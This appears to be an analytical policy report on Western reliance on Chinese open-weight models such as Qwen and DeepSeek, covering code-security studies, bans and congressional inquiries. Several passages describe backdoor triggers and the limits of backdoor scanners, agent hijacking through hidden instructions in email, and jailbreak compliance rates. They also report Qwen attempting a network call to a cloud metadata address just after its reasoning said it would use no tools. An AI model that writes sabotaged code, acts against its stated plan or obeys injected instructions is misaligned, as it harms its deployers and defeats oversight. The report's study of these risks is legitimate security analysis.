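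For a software firm, the ordinary failure rate is a bigger problem than the gap. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that more than half the apps failed even for the Chinese contractor, so anyone using this code needs other checks. The usual ones may not be enough, because the most important flaw was the lack of a check that a secret belonged to the user requesting it, and a scanner that searches source code for known bad patterns can easily overlook a missing check. Antipov reports that one such scanner, Semgrep with a set of Meta's rules, flagged two of 1,840 apps, while BaxBench's attacks broke into 1,144. Other rules might do better, but a firm would learn more by attacking the running app.

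### Accident or sabotage

Luria describes the earlier CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as "early evidence of backdoors", but neither company made that claim. Booz Allen says the models "did not generate backdoors" and, in its main report, that it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. Hirundo acknowledges in an appendix that its study cannot determine whether anyone put the gap there on purpose.

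CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggests emergent misalignment instead, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour has bad effects in unrelated areas. Training to satisfy Chinese content rules may have taught R1 to associate "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" with negative qualities, and this association may then have affected its code. R1's refusals offer some support for this explanation. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning and noting that the group was sensitive. Conflicting tendencies to help and to refuse might well make the code it does write worse.

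The pattern in Qwen3-Coder would also be an inefficient form of sabotage. An attacker who wanted access to American defence software would gain little by making a flaw appear in 70% of apps instead of 59%, and any other attacker could find the flaw just as easily. Deliberate backdoors can be far more reliable. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), working backdoors in small models produced the chosen misbehaviour almost every time the trigger appeared and left ordinary answers as accurate as before.

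Direct evidence of intent would be training data that paired particular clients with flawed code, or instructions from someone at Alibaba to create such data. The model's behaviour could be strong indirect evidence if the trigger were too specific to have arisen from ordinary text, or if it produced the same unusual flaw each time and that flaw were useful mainly to someone who already knew about it. Evidence of an accident would be American models also writing worse code for groups portrayed as bad in their training data. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both included Islamic State among the clients named in their prompts, which could have tested this, but neither gives a separate figure for it.

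In October, Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, acting as an agent, tried to send a test string to Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to contact 169.254.169.254, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026). Cloud servers use that address to look up information about themselves, which can include temporary passwords.

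Critics pointed out that those percentages do not describe normal use, because Cohere had already supplied the start of a network command (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*). The same article gives a more specific version of the innocent explanation, which is that a model could learn to save files to Alibaba's cloud by default if the simulated environments in which Alibaba trains its agents regularly did so. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said that the company's own models had picked up odd habits in training, and that intent was hard to determine. Alibaba had not responded to press enquiries when KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) appeared the next day.

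An accident can still do damage. Cohere estimates that agents taking 10 million turns a week might make as many as 100 of these calls.

### Whether an audit could find a backdoor

The code studies found a gap because the researchers guessed which words to try. A deliberate backdoor might respond to a phrase that no tester would think of. In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that uses three signals to look for such phrases without knowing them in advance.

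In a model with a backdoor, the trigger alters attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next word. The trigger's words attend mainly to one another and very little to the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much more predictable. A request for a poem about joy normally has many possible answers, but when the trigger is present, the model may give one fixed reply.

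The second signal is that models memorise some of their training text, and their memory of the examples that installed a backdoor tends to be especially strong. When Microsoft's researchers prompted a model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation, it sometimes reproduced parts of those examples, including the trigger. The third signal is that part of the trigger phrase, or a corrupted version of it, often works too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact wording.

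The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, breaks it into candidate phrases and ranks them by these signals. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. That range includes the small Qwen models that account for most downloads, but not Qwen3-Coder-30B or Qwen3.8-27B.

The scanner's main weakness is that it works best when a trigger produces a fixed response. Microsoft says that triggers leading to varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. A backdoor that made Qwen write many different kinds of flawed program would therefore be among the hardest to find. A clean scan would be mildly reassuring about some backdoors but would be little evidence against this one.

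Another approach compares a fine-tuned model with the original. Khilar subtracts the original's weights from the fine-tuned model's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed, and looks for words to which those changes respond unusually strongly. Khilar uses several clean models fine-tuned from the same original to establish which changes are normal. Without running the suspect model, the method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

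This could help the firm that made "Ava" in the earlier example check whether DeepSeek had added a trigger during distillation, provided the firm trusted Alibaba's pretrained checkpoint. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor in Alibaba's original, because the backdoor would be present in both models and subtracting one from the other would cancel it out. The clean derivatives would not help either, because they would have inherited it. There is no independently trained copy of Qwen to compare with, and nobody outside Alibaba could make one without the training data.

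Backdoors can survive fine-tuning. The activation-matching method of Haselhorst, Flek and Mai does not need a trusted original, but it can reveal differences only on the prompts tested. Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will detect. Those proofs do not cover every way of training a language model, and other theoretical work gives more reason for hope about backdoors learned from ordinary training data.

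Given these results, the fact that no one has found a backdoor in Qwen is weak evidence that it doesn't have one, though the results aren't evidence that it does. The same would be true of an American open-weight model. The difference is how far a user trusts the developer and the government that can give it orders.

### Weak guardrails

Agent hijacking does not require a backdoor. An attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This could happen, for example, if a company lets an agent read its email and act on requests.

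In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models that included tests of agent hijacking. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

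Because of the models chosen for the comparison, a large ratio does not show that Chinese origin is the cause. The American models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which their developers offer only as hosted services and can protect with additional filters. GPT-5 was also newer than R1-0528, and resistance to these attacks can improve quickly between versions. A company choosing a model to download would learn more from a comparison with OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American open-weight model that CAISI also tested.

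The jailbreak result matters less for reliance on Qwen than the hijacking result, because criminals can train the refusals out of any open-weight model. Hijacking harms the company that deployed the agent. Running the model locally does not prevent hijacking, because the malicious instructions arrive through the company's own email or web pages.

DeepSeek's results cannot be used to judge Qwen, because the two have different weights and training. A company planning to run an agent on Qwen would need to put harmless test instructions into the documents the agent reads and count how often the agent follows them. The company should run the same test on alternative models, and require a person's approval before any agent sends money, changes access rights or releases confidential files.

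## Official investigations, bans and the dispute over dependence

Governments acted against Chinese AI before most of these experiments were run, and they targeted DeepSeek. The company released R1 in January 2025, and its chatbot quickly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether good models needed so many expensive chips.

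The first security complaints were about DeepSeek's app, which stored users' conversations on servers in China. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). CyberScoop reported that the committee concluded the website and app were a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". That charge applies only to the hosted service, not to downloaded models that people run on their own computers.

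The early bans had the same focus, and only the 2026 American order clearly covers products that other companies make with DeepSeek's models.

| Ban on DeepSeek | Public use of the app | Government systems | Other companies' products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | Blocked | No separate rule | Not covered |
| Australia, February 2025 | Allowed | Banned | Not named |
| South Korea, February 2025 | New downloads suspended until April | Blocked at many ministries | Not covered |
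| United States, July 2026 | Allowed | Banned at civilian agencies | Banned at civilian agencies |

The US Department of Homeland Security signed its order on 24 July and published it in October. The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). National security systems are exempt, and private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes.

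None of these bans names Qwen. If a federal agency were using "Ava", a customer-service bot built on DeepSeek's version of Qwen2.5-32B, it would presumably have to remove it. It could keep a similar bot built on Alibaba's own instruct checkpoint, although both descend from the same pretrained weights. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, wants to close this gap. His No Adversarial AI Act would ban all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems, according to the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

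### The House investigation

In April 2026, Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee opened a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and added DoorDash in July. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen objected that Airbnb had chosen Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". Their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), cited security tests by CAISI, Cisco and CrowdStrike, but all three had mainly tested DeepSeek.

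The committees' report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, published on 20 November, contains much better information about use than any download count. Airbnb told the committees that a customised Qwen model powers an assistant handling about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that both run on servers in the United States, which the committees accept "substantially" reduces the risk of sending data to China. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Anysphere had built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, but this became public only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

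The committees drew five conclusions:

1. American companies use Chinese models widely, but this is hard to track because a download leaves no contract or invoice.
2. Companies choose the models for their price, flexibility and performance, and no American open-weight model matches the combination.
3. Chinese developers owe much of their progress to copying American models, and American firms sell them training data.
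4. Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to cash in.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour.

The companies' own answers support the conclusions about use and price, but much of the evidence for growing risk is about attackers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of a Zhipu model with strong hacking abilities from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen point to break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker who used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Those banks would have been just as exposed if they had never used Chinese AI themselves. For evidence of harm to users, the committees rely on the research into insecure code.

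They also cite Chinese military tenders, one requiring DeepSeek and another requiring models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The tenders show that the Chinese military finds the models useful, but not that the versions American companies download are dangerous.

Bot Mutiny's reporter, who read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation that the three companies had broken the law. Neither that account nor Prokerala's describes a Chinese model leaking data or sabotaging anything at any of the three. The committees also received classified briefings, reviewed companies' internal evaluations and wrote a classified annex, so the public cannot weigh any evidence of tampering they may have.

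### How well the Huawei comparison fits

The chairmen mainly argue that the United States has made this mistake before. In the report's foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee published with its findings, they recall that the House Intelligence Committee warned about Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2012. Small, mostly rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that Chinese telecom companies still had footholds in American networks despite the federal crackdown.

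The comparison overstates how much Qwen's users depend on Alibaba. A phone company relies on its supplier for software patches and spare parts, and has to send a crew to replace a radio on a tower. A company running Qwen locally can keep its model working without Alibaba. DoorDash said replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. These estimates may be optimistic, since DoorDash had reason to reassure its investigators, but switching models this way is still far easier than replacing physical equipment nationwide.

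Switching away from Qwen still takes work. If Airbnb wanted to replace Qwen in its assistant, it could fine-tune another model on the same support transcripts, but its engineers would also have to rewrite prompts that suited Qwen and test the new assistant on thousands of conversations before guests used it. They might also need to change software they had tuned to run Qwen efficiently. Switching gets harder the more a company customises Qwen without keeping good tests and records.

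The chairmen are right that models are harder to trace than radios. An inspector can find a Huawei label on a tower, but customers couldn't tell from Composer 2's name that it came from Moonshot. If the government ordered companies to remove Chinese models, many would first have to find out whether they had any.

### The distillation advisory

In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused Alibaba and five other Chinese companies of copying American models on a huge scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies say Alibaba used several Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its own models' skills, including programming and customer-service dialogue. The companies allegedly evaded regional blocks through resellers and broke the American developers' terms of use, "likely with Chinese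 government awareness".

If this is true, Alibaba wronged Anthropic and OpenAI, and Qwen is cheap partly because others paid for some of its development. But it is not evidence that Qwen harms its users, because copying a customer-service answer from Claude does not make the answer more dangerous.

The agencies address their advice to American AI companies, but their recommendation to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers could indirectly affect people who use Qwen. If a company returned slightly faulty code and Alibaba trained on it, developers who built on Qwen might inherit the faults.

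Punishing Alibaba could also affect Qwen's users. A pending House bill, H.R. 8283, would target foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. Sanctions might make American companies' lawyers reluctant to approve the next version of Qwen.

### Whether there will be a next version

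Users could lose access to new Qwen models because Alibaba changes its terms, stops publishing its best work or receives an order from Beijing.

The House chairmen warn that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Alibaba's 2024 licence for Qwen2.5-72B already required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask permission. Alibaba released the open-weight Qwen3 models under the irrevocable Apache 2.0 licence instead, so it can impose stricter terms on new models but cannot withdraw the rights it gave users of those Qwen3 models.

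Before it kept Qwen4-Max closed, Alibaba had already offered Qwen3-Max only as a hosted service. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January, in which technical staff wanted to publish all the weights while management put more emphasis on income from hosted access.

The Chinese government has not settled its own position. The Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. In May, at a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to register basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not publish models that bear on national security. Under such a scheme, small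 Qwen models would probably still be available to download, but Alibaba's strongest model might not be.

These are still proposals. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that China is unlikely to clamp down on open models for fear that dissidents will use them, because it already monitors its internet closely. Webster thinks China might do so if a model threatened its own cybersecurity.

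### Why China gives its models away

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company aimed to make Qwen the Android of the AI era. Google lets phone makers use Android's core code for free and earns money from the services around it. Alibaba can similarly hope that developers who start with free Qwen weights will later pay for its cloud services.

Android also shows how dependence can arise around open software. After the United States restricted trade with Huawei in 2019, Huawei could still use Android's open code, but its new phones lost Google's apps and became much harder to sell abroad. A similar break with Alibaba would do little harm to a company that uses only Qwen's weights, but much more to one that also relies on the hosted Max models and Alibaba's cloud.

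For Beijing, openness partly makes up for a shortage of chips. Chinese companies have too little computing power to serve everyone who wants their models, but outside developers can run and improve published weights on their own machines. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how wide adoption produces improvements that attract more users. Domestic chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to the published models. Cheung and Wang also cite security, since Chinese banks, ministries and the military can run open models offline, without a foreign supplier that could cut them off. Qwen's defenders in the West make the same argument about local use.

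Some Chinese scholars also expect political influence. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, writes that countries which adopt the models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". The House chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen therefore did not invent the strategy, but academics' hopes do not prove what Alibaba does. The strategy gives Beijing a reason not to plant a backdoor in a popular model, because its discovery would drive users away. That reason is weaker if the target is a ministry or defence contractor, which might be worth the risk.

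Many open-source developers see dependence on closed American services as the more immediate problem. In July 2026 Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an AI agent built on OpenAI's technology. Leading American models refused to help analyse the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the company used Zhipu's GLM-5.2, according to *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. A capable American open-weight model might have done just as well, so the episode is a better argument for open-weight models in general than for Chinese ones.

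Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says American labs are building in silos while China leads in open models (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). His company depends on people sharing models, so he has an interest in the matter. But in late 2024 he also worried publicly that Chinese dominance in AI could spread China's political limits on speech.

### What the remedies would change

Washington has mostly tried to compete with Chinese models instead of forbidding them. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for leading open models "founded on American values" and easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics. Talk of a ban grew in the summer of 2026, and Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that the United States was considering one on open-weight AI. By November, the White House was weighing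 a milder rule that would make companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

**Disclosure** would help buyers decide where to test, though it would not make Qwen's code any safer. The House committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. A hospital buying "Ava" would learn from the list that it contained weights from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and could ask the vendor for its security tests. The vendor would have to keep records for every component, a modest burden for a large company but a nuisance for a small one that combines many downloaded models. Public disclosure would also put off some customers whatever the tests showed, which is part of the White House's purpose.

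**American open models** would reduce the risk from losing Chinese supply and, if their developers trained them differently, the political slant. The House chairmen want the government to give developers of these models computing power and to use the models itself. Another bill advancing in Congress in September would promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Taxpayers would bear much of the cost, and users would pay only to switch if the American models were as good and as cheap as the Chinese ones.

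Several are already available, including Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Thinking Machines' Inkling. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released another, Ergo, and presented it as an alternative to Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat Ergo on two coding tests. A company may not need the stronger model to summarise support calls, but if it writes software, the weaker one could take up more of its engineers' time than the change of supplier was worth.

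Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, goes further by calling for American labs dedicated to open models, with thousands of advanced chips and a commitment to publish training data and methods as well as weights. Outsiders could then search the data for planted examples or retrain the model for comparison, which they cannot do with Qwen. But training at that scale is expensive, and a developer that publishes everything has little left to sell.

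**Procurement bans** would protect government work from all the risks of relying on Alibaba, including slant and flaws that no test has found. The House committees would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver. A company like Airbnb could still use Qwen for ordinary customer service. Agencies and contractors would have to pay for replacements and prove where their models came from.

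A ban would also need to define what counts as a Chinese model. Nous Research is American, but its Arete-27B is a retrained Qwen. The only Alibaba component in Naver's entry in South Korea's programme was an image encoder. If the rule covered every inherited component, a contractor might have to discard a product because of a part that never handles text. If it covered only models that a Chinese company released under its own name, a vendor could comply by fine-tuning Qwen and renaming it.
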